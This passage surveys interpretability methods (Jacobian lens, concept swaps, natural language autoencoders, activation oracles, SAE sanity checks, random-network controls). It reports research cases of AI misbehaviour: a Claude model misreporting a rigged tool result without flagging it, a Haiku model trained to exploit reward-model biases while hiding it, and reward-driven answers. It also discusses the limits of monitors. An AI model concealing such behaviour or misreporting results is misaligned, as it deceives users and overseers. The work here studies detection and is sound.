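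The averaging matters because a concept's effect depends on the prompt. In the leg-counting prompt, strengthening "spider" slightly would raise the logit of "8". In a story about an attic, it might raise "web" or "dust". Averaged over many texts, these effects mostly cancel, leaving the tendency to make the model say "spider". Averaging could also hide a concept whose effects vary too much between texts. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) therefore analyses both the size of a variable's effect and its consistency over time and across contexts. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) proposes building the lens only from the pairs of positions with the largest Jacobians, because the others act as noise.

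*J-Space* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, compares the two lenses on Gemma 3 4B using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The Jacobian lens ranked "spiders" first at layers 22 to 24 of 34, followed by words such as "legs" and "claws". The logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26. This is one prompt with a well-known intermediate step, so it illustrates the difference between the lenses but doesn't measure it.

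The lens doesn't capture much of an activation. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main model the Anthropic researchers studied, an activation in the middle layers typically contained about 25 lens vectors at above-chance strength. Together, these vectors explained at most about 10% of its variance beyond what random directions would explain.

### Swapping "spider" for "ant"

A high rank for "spider" shows only that such an activation tends to make the model mention spiders across other texts. To test whether the concept matters on a given prompt, the researchers swap it for another. They write the activation as

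h = a s + b t + r

where s is the lens vector for the original word, t is the vector for the replacement, and r is the part perpendicular to both. They then exchange the two amounts:

h′ = b s + a t + r

If the activation contains 2 units of "spider" and 0.1 of "ant", the edited one contains 0.1 of "spider" and 2 of "ant". The amounts a and b have to be solved for together, because projecting onto each vector separately would include the overlap between them. For example, if the two vectors have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.5, the projection onto "ant" is 0.1 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.1, 1 of which comes from "spider". Unlike an interchange intervention, the swap requires no second prompt, so the new amount of "ant" isn't taken from a real input and may not be one that occurs naturally.

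On the leg-counting prompt, "spider" appeared in the lens at the middle layers. Swapping it for "ant" at every position changed the model's top answer from "8" to "6", the number of legs on an ant. If the model had gone straight from "legs" and "webs" to "8", the edit should not have had this effect.

The swap also worked on a planned rhyme, like those researchers had earlier traced with attribution graphs. After "The soldier marched into the night", the model planned to end the next line with "fight" and wrote "the coming fight". When the swap replaced "fight" with "light", the model wrote "the morning light", so the edit also changed the word before the rhyme.

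The researchers then tested 50 factual questions with a known intermediate step, choosing each replacement at random from the same category. The answer that matched the replacement became the model's top answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The test was strict because the edit had to produce that particular answer.

These swaps might instead have worked because the lens vector for "spider" contains a little of the vector for "8", so that swapping the animals also swapped the numbers directly. To check this, the researchers compared swapping the intermediate concepts with swapping the answers themselves, starting at different layers. If the animal vectors worked only because they contained the numbers, both swaps should have worked at the same depth. Swapping the intermediate concepts took effect about 17% earlier in the network, which suggests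 that the model used the animal before it had worked out the number.

### The part of a probe that changes the answer

A probe might identify "spider" more accurately than the lens does, so the researchers also tested how much of a probe's causal effect the lens captures. They used 90 two-step questions. For each intermediate concept, they collected prompts that implied it through different clues and asked different things about it. Each concept's probe was the average activation on its prompts minus the average activation over all the concepts.

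They then approximated each probe as a sum of 25 lens vectors, which typically explained only 10% to 15% of the probe's variance. They swapped each part of the probe, the sum and the remainder, for the corresponding part of another concept's probe.

| What the researchers swapped | Answers that changed as expected |
|---|---|
| The lens vectors for the two words | 60% |
| The lens part of the probe | 61% |
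| The remainder of the probe | 28% |
| The remainder, with the lens part held at its original value | 6% |

The last row is a mediation test like the earlier one with the two CVs. Most of the remainder's effect disappeared when later layers could not change the concept's lens coordinates. Later layers had apparently derived the new concept from the remainder and then represented it along the lens vectors.

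As in the experiments on truth and years of birth, much of what the probe picked up had little direct effect on the answer. Most of the effect came from the small lens part, although it explained much less of the probe's variance than the rest did.

Edit size alone doesn't explain the difference. In a related experiment with all edits scaled to the same size, the model chose an item from a category, such as a sport, and then named it. Swapping lens vectors brought the new item into the model's top five answers in 88% of trials, compared with 59% for swapping the lens part of a concept's representation and 5% for swapping the remainder. But the lens vectors were built to affect which concept the model names, so the two-step questions are stronger evidence that the model uses them to reason.

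### One passage, four tasks

Even when a word appears in the lens, the model may not be using it for the task. The clearest evidence comes from the experiment with the Spanish passage mentioned at the start. It used eight passages whose language was obvious but never stated, and gave the model four kinds of task: naming the language, answering a question that depended on it, continuing the passage, and saying whether the passage switched languages partway through.

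The researchers edited the activations within the question, swapping the lens vector for the passage's actual language with the vector for another language. The results for the Spanish passage were as follows.

| Task | Normal answer | Answer after swapping "Spanish" for "French" |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
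| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency used before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Detect an inserted French sentence | Yes | Yes |

Across the eight passages, the name of the language, such as "Spanish", appeared in the lens about equally often in all four kinds of task. But the swap changed nearly every answer that named the language or relied on it for a further inference, and left continuation and detection largely unaffected. Someone who had only read the lens might have wrongly concluded that the model continued in Spanish because of the "Spanish" vector.

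The model may have used the passage's own tokens to continue it, and the researchers left those tokens unedited. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the lens vectors at those tokens are irrelevant to continuing the passage.

In a second experiment, the researchers edited every position and used passages whose lines were all about the same length. When the model continued such a passage, it broke its lines at roughly the right width, but no line lengths appeared in the lens, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties did not move the line breaks. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared in the lens, and the same swap changed the answer from "46" to "65". When they asked only for the first letter of the number, the swap changed the answer from "F" to "S". The model therefore represented line length in one form for writing and in another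 for answering questions.

The researchers call tasks such as continuation "automatic", but they have no rule for predicting which tasks depend on the lens vectors. In a broader test, they removed the ten most active lens vectors at each position across many layers, except those for words the model was about to say. Accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero in the strongest version of this test. The removal barely affected sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions. Performance on school mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it had to answer immediately, presumably because the written steps replaced intermediate results it would otherwise have to keep in its activations.

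### Where the lens fails

Each lens vector corresponds to one token, so the lens can't directly show a concept that takes several tokens to write. For example, "prompt injection" (an attack that hides instructions in the text a model reads) appears as "prompt" and "injection", which the reader has to connect. A more abstract concept may be spread over many tokens or may not appear at all. In roughly the first third of the network, the lists are mostly noise. The researchers don't know whether early layers lack concepts of this kind or represent them in a form the lens can't detect. In the last few layers, the lens mostly shows the next word of the output.

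Swaps also often fail when the same vector is used for many kinds of question. The researchers used prompts about the capital, language and continent of France, among others, and made the same swap from "France" to "China" in each. In the best cases, the answers became China's capital, language and continent. Across countries, months, animals and number words, only 76 of 192 swaps made the expected answer the model's top choice. Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101. Failures were most common when the original concept had appeared only weakly in the lens. Swaps of number words failed most often, perhaps because the model represents small numbers along directions that don't match their lens vectors.

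A swap can also fail because it is made at the wrong layer. *MicroLens* (2026) found that, in prompts asking for a word's opposite, a swap works only after the lens can read both words and before later tokens have copied the relevant information. For the question whose answer is "due", replacing "undue" with "rural" produced "urban", but only at layers 18 to 20. At layer 12 the lens showed only formatting tokens, and from layer 21 the later tokens had already copied the information. For "comfortable" and "unfold", the swap could not work at any layer, because "comfortable" first appeared among the lens's top five words at layer 23. A failed swap at one layer is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use the concept.

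The list also doesn't show how its words are related, so if "nurse", "patient" and "blame" are all near the top, a reader can't tell who is blaming whom. *A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) tested whether models use these lens directions to assign concepts to roles. Edits along the directions did not change the assignments, although steering along them did affect two of the three models' statements about roles. A lens might help a monitor detect what a model would state about who did what, without revealing the assignment the model uses. This limitation matters most when a harmless situation and a dangerous one involve the same concepts in different roles.

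### Outside tests of the lens

Anthropic released code for the lens and invited several outside experts, including Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, to comment on the paper. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda describes working with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia to repeat many of the experiments on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. They built their lens from 25 prompts instead of 1,000, because Anthropic had found in its comparisons that even 10 worked almost as well.

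The replication succeeded for the experiments on intermediate concepts in other languages and on misspelled words. Swapping the item that the model was about to name had a weak effect. The experiments on rhymes and arithmetic failed, which Nanda thinks could be due to mistakes in the replication or to Qwen being a weaker model.

On two-step questions, swapping the intermediate concept had some effect, but swapping the answer always worked better. A model could produce this result without reasoning in two steps. To name the capital of the country that makes champagne, it could work out in parallel that the question is about something French and that it asks for a capital, then add the two to get "Paris". Swapping "France" would change the answer because the vectors for "France" and "Paris" both contain something like "Frenchness". Nanda suspects that the questions Qwen could answer were too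 easy to distinguish this from two-step reasoning. He doesn't think it explains the results on Claude, where swapping the intermediate concept worked at earlier layers than swapping the answer.

Qwen's vocabulary contains many Chinese phrases as single tokens, and on ambiguous text the lens often displayed ones meaning "what does it mean". An English vocabulary might have hidden this. Given the sentence "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", Qwen normally explained the pun. After the researchers steered against these tokens, it praised the egg's nutritional value instead. They picked that example by hand, but also measured a larger fall in the model's ability to resolve ambiguity across more cases. Nanda calls the result preliminary, since steering could have damaged the model in some other way.

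Nanda considers the lens useful for suggesting explanations but less so for confirming them, because nobody has measured well how often it produces false positives. Swaps provide some of the missing confirmation, though they use the same approximate vectors. Nanda expects errors in those vectors to matter more when researchers edit activations than when they only read them. An edit may change only part of the intended concept and add something unrelated.

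### Natural language autoencoders

Two months before the lens, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presented a tool that writes about an activation in ordinary prose. The tool consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation in place of one token's embedding and describes the activation in words. The reconstructor, which has only the layers up to the one being studied, predicts the original activation from that description.

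If z is the verbaliser's description of h, and R(z) is the activation that the reconstructor produces from it, training minimises

loss = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

This is the reconstruction error of a sparse autoencoder, except that a passage of text replaces the list of feature values. The researchers report the result as

variance explained = 1 − loss / average of ‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average would score 0 and a perfect reconstruction would score 1. The autoencoders in the paper reached 0.6 to 0.8, so between a fifth and two fifths of the variance was still missing.

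Each training step updates both models. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, with the description as its input and the real activation as its target. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement instead, because gradients can't pass through the separate words it produces. It writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones with lower reconstruction error more likely.

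The loss does not require a description to be true or even readable. The two models could end up using a private code in which "purple Tuesday" stands for a spider. In some early experiments, the descriptions became garbled while the variance explained kept rising. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both models on summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 guessed what a language model would be thinking about at the end of a passage. They also penalised the verbaliser for drifting too far from its earlier way of writing.

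They then looked for a hidden code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the useful information must be in the ordinary meaning of the text. The descriptions could still be false, because a false statement that always accompanied the same kind of activation could help the reconstructor as much as a true one.

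### Editing an explanation

To change an activation, a researcher edits the description and runs both versions through the reconstructor. If z is the original text and z′ the edited one, the difference gives a steering direction:

Δ = R(z′) − R(z)

h′ = h + α‖h‖ Δ / ‖Δ‖

The strength α sets the size of the edit relative to the activation. Subtracting the two reconstructions also removes any error they share.

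Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on Claude Opus 4.6 with the couplet about the carrot and the starving rabbit. At the line break after the first line, the description repeatedly mentioned a rabbit, which fits the earlier finding that another Claude model chose its rhyme at that point. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" throughout the description. When the edit was strong enough, the model stopped writing "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common rhymes, as in a line ending with "a ferocious mouse".

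The edit succeeded only about half the time, and some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction, instead of adding the difference, had no effect in Opus 4.6. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the same replacement consistently produced "mouse" when made at the layer where earlier work had located the planning. The tool may therefore have described the plan in Opus correctly, but at a layer where changing it had little effect.

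The word "mouse" was in the edited description, so the edit might just have made the model more likely to say it. A second experiment avoided this problem. The prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, followed by a request for a random odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, whereas it always gave an odd number without the formula.

According to the descriptions of the activation at the end of the formula, even numbers would be rewarded. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in five descriptions, averaged the resulting directions, and added the average to the activation at that token only. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, while adding a random direction had less effect. The edit hadn't added "odd" or any particular number to the descriptions, so it must have changed something the model used to choose a number.

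It is less clear that the model now expected a penalty, because erasing the information about the reward should also have made it follow the request for an odd number. A better test would use a prompt that asks for an even number and penalises even numbers, and then change "penalty" to "reward". The original behaviour was also fragile. The share of even numbers depended on the size of the reward, and the researchers could not reproduce the effect through Anthropic's public interface.

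### Russian replies and an ignored tool result

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. One prompt that got a Russian reply mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". The descriptions of the model's activations had also referred to Russian before that word appeared. Across five conversations, each with a reply in a different language, the descriptions mentioned the language of the reply well before it began, while references to other foreign languages stayed near zero.

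This suggested that the model had learned to look for signs of a user's "real" native language. The researchers suspected that the cause was faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. They later found such examples, which strongly supports their explanation of where the behaviour came from. To test separately whether the early representation of Russian caused a particular reply, they could change that representation and see whether the model answered in English.

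In the case of the ignored tool result, the model had the relevant information but gave more weight to something else. A user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model answered 491 without mentioning the conflict, although it was instructed to report tool results accurately.

The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool and later relied on that answer. An attribution graph supported this account. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model read the problem, and they influenced the final answer more than the features for numbers ending in 92 that were active at the tool's output. A more direct test would be to suppress the features for 91 and see whether the model then reported 492.

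Some descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model misreported the tool's result. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore think the model registered the discrepancy as it answered and had not planned to deceive the user. The attribution graph supports the claim about the early calculation but has no bearing on deception, so the descriptions are the only evidence on that point.

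### Checking claims that may be invented

The verbaliser often generates made-up claims, which researchers call confabulation. Given a text about Korean historical records, it generated the false claim that the text cited a particular set of royal annals. Such errors are easy to miss because they usually fit the text's subject. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat as training continued, even though the reconstructions improved.

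The researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 split descriptions into claims and compare each one with the original text to find out which claims deserve more trust. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names, quotations or other details. Claims that also appeared in the descriptions of nearby tokens were more likely to be true. The researchers therefore look for themes that recur across many descriptions and place little weight on a single detail.

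The reconstructor provides another way to check a claim, because deleting one that describes something in the activation should make the reconstruction worse. On average, deleting true claims raised the error more than deleting false ones, but the results were too noisy to show whether any one claim was true. Deleting false claims about a related subject also raised the error more than deleting false claims about an unrelated one, which makes sense if mentioning a Korean king helps the reconstructor even when the claim names the wrong king.

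All of these checks concern statements about the text, which a reader can compare with the text itself, but there is no similar record of what the model was thinking. The verbaliser is a full language model that can make its own inferences, so it might add "spider" to its description of an activation that contains only "webs". A linear probe or a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has much less capacity to do this. SAE features generally supported the verbaliser's descriptions, but the descriptions were often more specific than the features, so the extra detail remains unconfirmed.

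An autoencoder's text can also mislead by leaving something out. In one test, the researchers studied a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku trained to exploit supposed biases in reward models while hiding that it was doing so. An autoencoder for a layer just before the middle of the network produced text that mentioned reward models and their biases. The text from one for a layer two thirds of the way through often mentioned particular biases, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the connection to reward models. A researcher with only the second autoencoder might have concluded that the model didn't represent the reason for its behaviour.

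Running the tool widely enough to avoid such gaps takes a lot of compute. For the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, the reinforcement learning stage of training alone took a day and a half on 16 Nvidia H100 processors. Each description then requires about 500 tokens of output, so describing every token of a long conversation is impractical. The Jacobian lens needs only one matrix multiplication per layer before the usual unembedding, so a researcher can use it to find tokens worth describing in full.

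### Asking questions about an activation

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about an activation, such as "What language is this text in?" Fraser-Taliente and colleagues credit the name to Karvonen and colleagues. Researchers train an oracle on questions whose answers they already know. For example, they might instruct an assistant to build a paradox about quantum mechanics, save an activation from later in the conversation, and train the oracle to answer that the assistant is discussing quantum paradoxes.

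Training penalises an oracle's wrong answers directly, which gives it a clearer standard of truth than an autoencoder has. But researchers can only build training examples from facts they can establish independently. They know what was in the model's instructions, but usually not whether the model represented a suspicion that it left out of its output. Using an oracle to detect such a suspicion assumes that what it learned from questions with known answers generalises.

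The question can also suggest the answer. An oracle asked whether the model thinks the user is Russian may say yes because the question makes Russian seem likely. An autoencoder receives no such hint, so a mention of Russian in its output is better evidence. In the oracles that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained, rewording a question raised or lowered scores by up to ten percentage points. One oracle, asked about a model's reply to a request for help bypassing electronic locks, gave a confident but made-up explanation about memorable brand names.

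The researchers made these oracles by further training verbalisers on questions and answers. The oracles did better than ones trained from an ordinary copy of Opus 4.6. However, a simpler preparation, training a model to reproduce the words just before an activation, often worked about as well and required fewer resources. The oracles' weaknesses may also partly reflect their training data, which came from a single narrow set of questions.

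### Testing descriptions with planted concepts

Nanda did not trust natural language autoencoders enough to treat their descriptions as the right answers when judging the Jacobian lens. The two tools often agreed, but they could share errors because both rely on the relation between a model's activations and its vocabulary.

Viswanath replied with a test with a known answer. He added chosen concepts to a model's activations, some along the lens vectors and some outside them. When asked, the model named only the concepts along the lens vectors, while the autoencoder named both kinds. It gave no false positives in four controls, which included random directions, mislabelled concepts and activations with nothing added.

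This is evidence that an autoencoder can read information that the lens doesn't show and the model can't report. It is weaker evidence about ordinary activations, where a concept may be faint, mixed with related ones, or absent but easy to guess from the context. Viswanath suggests testing natural cases next, such as the line-counting task. That task would be a useful test because the line length is known, the model has been shown to use it to break lines, and it doesn't appear in the lens unless someone asks for it.

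## Checking the tools against known answers, random networks and theory

The tools described so far rarely come with an error rate, because nobody knows in advance which concepts a large model represents or how it uses them. Researchers can test a tool on cases where they already know the right answer. They can also run it on a network that has learned nothing, where whatever the tool finds can't be a result of learning.

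### Planted features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made artificial activations with known contents. They drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions, and built each activation by adding about 20 of them at varying strengths. They then trained four kinds of SAE on the activations. Each SAE had the right dictionary size and the right target for the number of active features. For every planted direction fᵢ, they looked for the closest learned direction:

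recovery of fᵢ = the highest cosine similarity between fᵢ and any learned direction dⱼ

In the first test, every planted direction was equally common. Three kinds of SAE explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions. One of them, BatchTopK, matched only 3 of the 3,200 with a cosine above 0.8. The fourth kind, TopK, recovered 99.9% of the directions. TopK keeps exactly the same number of features for every activation, while the others apply softer limits, which Korznikov and colleagues think leave more room for alternative solutions.

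In the second, more realistic test, some directions appeared in about one activation in 16 and others in one in 300,000. All four SAEs now explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the directions, and the other three SAEs recovered 7% to 9%. Nearly all the recovered directions were among the most common. An SAE could therefore easily miss a concept that is rare in ordinary text, such as "this prompt is a safety test".

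These activations may be harder to decompose than real ones because they have more active features relative to their dimensions. The number of active features is 20% of the number of dimensions, whereas the SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained on Gemma 2 2B used 80 to 320 features to reconstruct activations with 2,304 dimensions, or 3% to 14%. They are also easier in one way, because the planted features are independent of each other. Either way, the experiment shows that a good reconstruction doesn't guarantee the right directions.

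### Benchmarks on trained models

Researchers don't choose which features a language model learns, so benchmarks use tasks where researchers agree on which variable a solution needs. They can't check directly for that variable inside the model, but they can work out how editing it should change the model's answer if a tool has found it.

RAVEL, a 2024 benchmark, uses facts about entities such as cities. To test an SAE, researchers encode the activation for "Paris" and train a mask that selects which feature values to replace with those from "Tokyo". After a good edit, the model places Paris in Japan but still says people there speak French. The score averages how often the intended attribute changes and how often the others stay the same. If 80% of edits change the country and 60% leave the language alone, the score is 0.7. Because the mask is learned, the score reflects the best set of features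 a search can find, rather than a set a researcher picked by label.

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) compares methods in two ways, using four tasks and five models. In the first, a method ranks the model's components and connections by importance, and the benchmark measures how much of the behaviour is preserved as the circuit built from the top-ranked parts grows. The score is the area under the curve of behaviour preserved against circuit size, so methods score higher when they explain the behaviour with few parts. In the second, a method splits an activation into parts and selects the part thought to hold a given variable. The benchmark changes that part and checks whether the model's answer changes as expected.

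In the benchmark's first results, methods that score components by attribution or learn which ones to mask did best at finding circuits. DAS did best at finding variables, and SAE features did no better than plain neurons. DAS had an advantage because it learns directions from the outcomes of swaps, which are also what the benchmark scores. Its top score doesn't show that the model normally uses the directions it finds, because those directions may rely on the dormant pathways described earlier.

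*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports on later entries to both contests. Combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects improved the circuits. Methods with nonlinear parts made substantial gains on variables.

| Benchmark | What a method has to do | Results |
|---|---|---|
| RAVEL | Change one attribute of an entity and leave the others alone | In 2026, ordinary SAEs scored 0.72 to 0.74 and partly random ones up to 0.78 |
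| MIB | Find the components behind a behaviour, or the part of an activation that holds a variable | Attribution and learned masks led on components and DAS on variables, before the nonlinear entries |
| AxBench | Detect a named concept, and steer the model towards it | Difference in means beat SAE features at detection, and prompting beat them at steering |
| SAEBench | Rebuild activations, isolate concepts in single features, and support edits such as removing gender bias (SAEs only) | BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs were among the leaders |

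### Features that are random by design

Korznikov and colleagues trained the partly random SAEs in the table to find out how much of a good score comes from learning the right features. They trained them on Gemma 2 2B, holding some parts at random values. In one version, they gave every feature a fixed random direction and trained only the encoder. In another, they kept the encoder's weights random, which largely determined in advance what would activate each feature. In a third, they trained the directions but kept each one's cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or higher.

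The third version nearly matched ordinary SAEs. It scored 0.87 against 0.90 on how well labels predict when a feature is active, 0.69 against 0.72 on detecting a concept with a single feature, and 0.73 against 0.72 on RAVEL.

But with a limit of 0.8, the SAE's features could still capture a great deal about the model, so calling them random is misleading. If r is the random starting direction and u is any direction perpendicular to it, both of length 1, the SAE can learn 0.8r + 0.6u, which has a cosine of 0.6 with u. Two unrelated directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

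The SAEs with completely fixed directions are a better test, and their results were mixed. One explained 58% of the variance, compared with 85% for an ordinary SAE of the same type, and such SAEs scored 0.57 to 0.62 on RAVEL. Learned directions score better on these evaluations. But in one comparison, random and learned directions tied at 0.70 when a single feature was used to detect a concept. The dictionary had 73,728 features, so some will line up with almost any concept by luck.

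### Networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found brain regions that apparently predicted the emotions in the pictures. They had run many statistical tests without allowing for how many would succeed by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reproduces the mistake with a copy of BERT that has random weights. It averages the activations for each of 300 film-review sentences, splits each layer's activations into principal components, and tests whether each component correlates with the sentiment of the text. Some correlations passed the usual threshold of p < 0.05.

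About one test in 20 passes a significance threshold of 0.05 when there is no real effect, so 200 such tests would produce about ten false findings. Dividing the threshold by the number of tests should remove these false findings.

A simple probe also predicted sentiment from the random network better than chance, and no correction for the number of tests fixes that. Random layers still turn different words into different activations, so a probe can learn that "awful" tends to appear in bad reviews. To separate what a network has learned from what any network would pass on, the paper compares its score T with the scores of B randomised copies:

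p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least T) / (B + 1)

With 20 copies, none of which does as well as the trained network, p is 1/21, or about 0.048.

The paper used 100 random copies for each of three well-known kinds of probe. For sentiment in BERT, every layer did much better than guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random copies, although the later layers were starting to do better. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did better than the random copies. The third probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from activations in Pythia-160m. For this probe, the copies kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the layers above them. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variance in location, and the output of the last random layer still accounted for about 38%. The trained layers did clearly better than that by the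 end of the network, but most of the location information was already in the embeddings.

A network that fails this test may still contain the information and use it. BERT can use the part-of-speech information in its embeddings whether or not its layers add to it. The comparison is most useful for a concept that no individual word reveals, such as a spider that the prompt describes without naming. A random network should score low on such a concept, and a high score for the trained network would show that it had combined the words to represent the concept.

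### Labels for an untrained model

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran the same kind of check on SAEs. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Some copies had the models' initial weights, from before training, and others had random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones. The researchers trained SAEs on each copy, had Llama 3.1 70B label 100 features per SAE, and tested whether a model could use each label to tell which marked words activated the feature.

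In the larger models, labels for the random networks worked about as well as labels for the trained ones. Scores fell to near chance only in a control that replaced each word's embedding with new random noise every time the word appeared. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smallest models.

The features themselves were different. Many of those in the random networks responded to one word or a few, and "activates on the word 'however'" is an easy label to get right. Heap and colleagues measured this with the entropy of the tokens that activate a feature,

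H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ

where pₖ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token k. A feature that responds only to "spider" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight different tokens has an entropy of 3. In trained models, the average rose from layer to layer, as it should if later features stand for more abstract concepts. In random ones it stayed low.

Entropy can't replace the label test, because the noise control had high entropy too. A feature that activates on many different words may be abstract or meaningless. As evidence that it represents more than a single word, a feature must both pass the label test and activate on varied words.

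Circuit searches have the same weakness. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that Méloux and colleagues searched small networks exhaustively in 2025 and found many incompatible explanations of the same behaviour, including in random networks.

No single control would have caught all of these errors.

| Source of the false finding | Control that would reveal it |
|---|---|
| Many tests, a few of which succeed by chance | A stricter threshold that allows for the number of tests |
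| A probe that memorises its examples | Shuffled labels, with scoring on new examples |
| Information that the words already carry | The same network with random weights, or a probe on the embeddings alone |
| Features that stand for single words | Random weights together with token entropy |
| A dictionary so large that something always fits | An SAE with fixed random directions |

Shuffling the labels would not have revealed the problem with the sentiment probe, for example. "Awful" really is linked to bad reviews, so the probe would have done better with the real labels than with shuffled ones on the random network too. The paper also lists randomly rotating the activations as a control. This can test a claim about individual neurons but not a linear probe, because a linear probe works just as well on rotated activations.

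These controls take little compute by the field's standards because they don't require retraining the language model. However, they only test whether a finding depends on what the network learned, and a trained network can represent a concept better than every random copy does without ever using that concept.

### Matching interventions

Causal abstraction is a theory of what it means for a network to carry out a particular algorithm. In the leg-counting example, the algorithm's only intermediate variable is the animal. The theory requires a translation, τ, from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. The network implements the algorithm if interventions match under that translation:

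answer of the network with h set to c = answer of the algorithm with "animal" set to τ(c)

If τ maps an activation to "dog", then inserting that activation into the spider prompt must produce "4", because setting the animal to "dog" in the algorithm gives 4. The same must hold for every other animal and prompt. Interchange intervention accuracy estimates how often this holds.

A concept may be spread over many neurons, so researchers first rewrite the activation in new coordinates, using a reversible function φ. They swap some of the new coordinates and then convert back:

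h′ = φ⁻¹(φ(h_b), with the chosen coordinates replaced by those of φ(h_s))

As before, h_b comes from the receiving prompt and h_s from the source prompt. In DAS, φ is linear and only rotates or reflects the activation, but the theory allows any reversible function.

### A map that fits anything

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved the theorem mentioned earlier, that an arbitrarily complex φ can match any algorithm for a task to any network that solves it, so the theory is empty if φ is unrestricted. The proof makes five assumptions. The possible inputs must be countable, as texts are. At every layer, different inputs must produce different activations, and each answer must be reachable from some activation. The algorithm's steps must fit into the order of the network's layers, and the network must get the task right.

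An example with two coordinates shows why. Let φ send the activation for one prompt to (0, 0) and the activation for another to (1, 1), and let the first coordinate represent the algorithm's variable. Swapping that coordinate from the second prompt into the first gives (1, 0). No ordinary prompt produces this point, so the network's normal behaviour doesn't determine which activation it should stand for. An unrestricted φ⁻¹ can send it to whichever activation makes the network give the answer that the algorithm predicts. Since different inputs have different activations, φ can do this separately for every pair of inputs, like a lookup table. A linear map can't, because where it sends the ordinary activations largely determines which activations correspond to points like (1, 0).

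The theorem shows that such maps exist, but researchers might never find one, so Sutter and colleagues tried to learn some. They used sentences like the earlier one about Mary and John, and an algorithm whose single variable records the order of the names. Their nonlinear φ was a reversible neural network. On new examples, it reached perfect or nearly perfect accuracy in Pythia models with random weights. It also matched the algorithm to trained models too small to do the task, though less accurately.

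Training reduced how complex the map had to be. Pythia-410m began to learn the task at around step 3,000. An eight-layer φ fitted almost perfectly before, at and after that point, so its score could not show whether the model had learned the task. The scores of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's performance and came close to perfect only when it was fully trained.

In a task about whether pairs of vectors are equal, one algorithm only copied the first vector. No map could match it, not even the nonlinear ones, and accuracy stayed near 50%. Sutter and colleagues think their φ was too small, since other tests suggested that the information was available. A failure to fit therefore doesn't reliably rule out an algorithm either.

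Restricting φ to linear maps removes the triviality, but it assumes that networks store information linearly. If a model represented the animal along a curve, a linear search might miss it, leading researchers to conclude wrongly that the model skips that step. The assumption has some support. Geiger and colleagues wrote in August 2025 that nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable nonlinearly, although small recurrent networks do so when they learn to repeat sequences. But researchers have mostly searched with linear tools, which weakens this evidence.

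Hewitt and Liang's control tasks for probes suggest a remedy, which is to fit the same kind of map to a version of the network with random weights and count only how much better the map does on the trained network. This comparison would also help interpret the gains from nonlinear methods in the MIB contest. Those gains might come from variables that linear methods miss or from maps that supply part of the answer, and a researcher can't tell which from a benchmark score alone.

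### Two explanations, one network

Simple maps don't guarantee a unique explanation either. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proves this with a network small enough to check by hand. The input X is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, both copy it, and the output is 1 if either node is 1.

To test the circuit that contains only A, a researcher sets B to 0. The output still equals X for every input, so the circuit is perfectly faithful. The circuit that contains only B is equally faithful, and so is the one with both. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't settle whether to choose the one with A or the one with B, because A and B are interchangeable.

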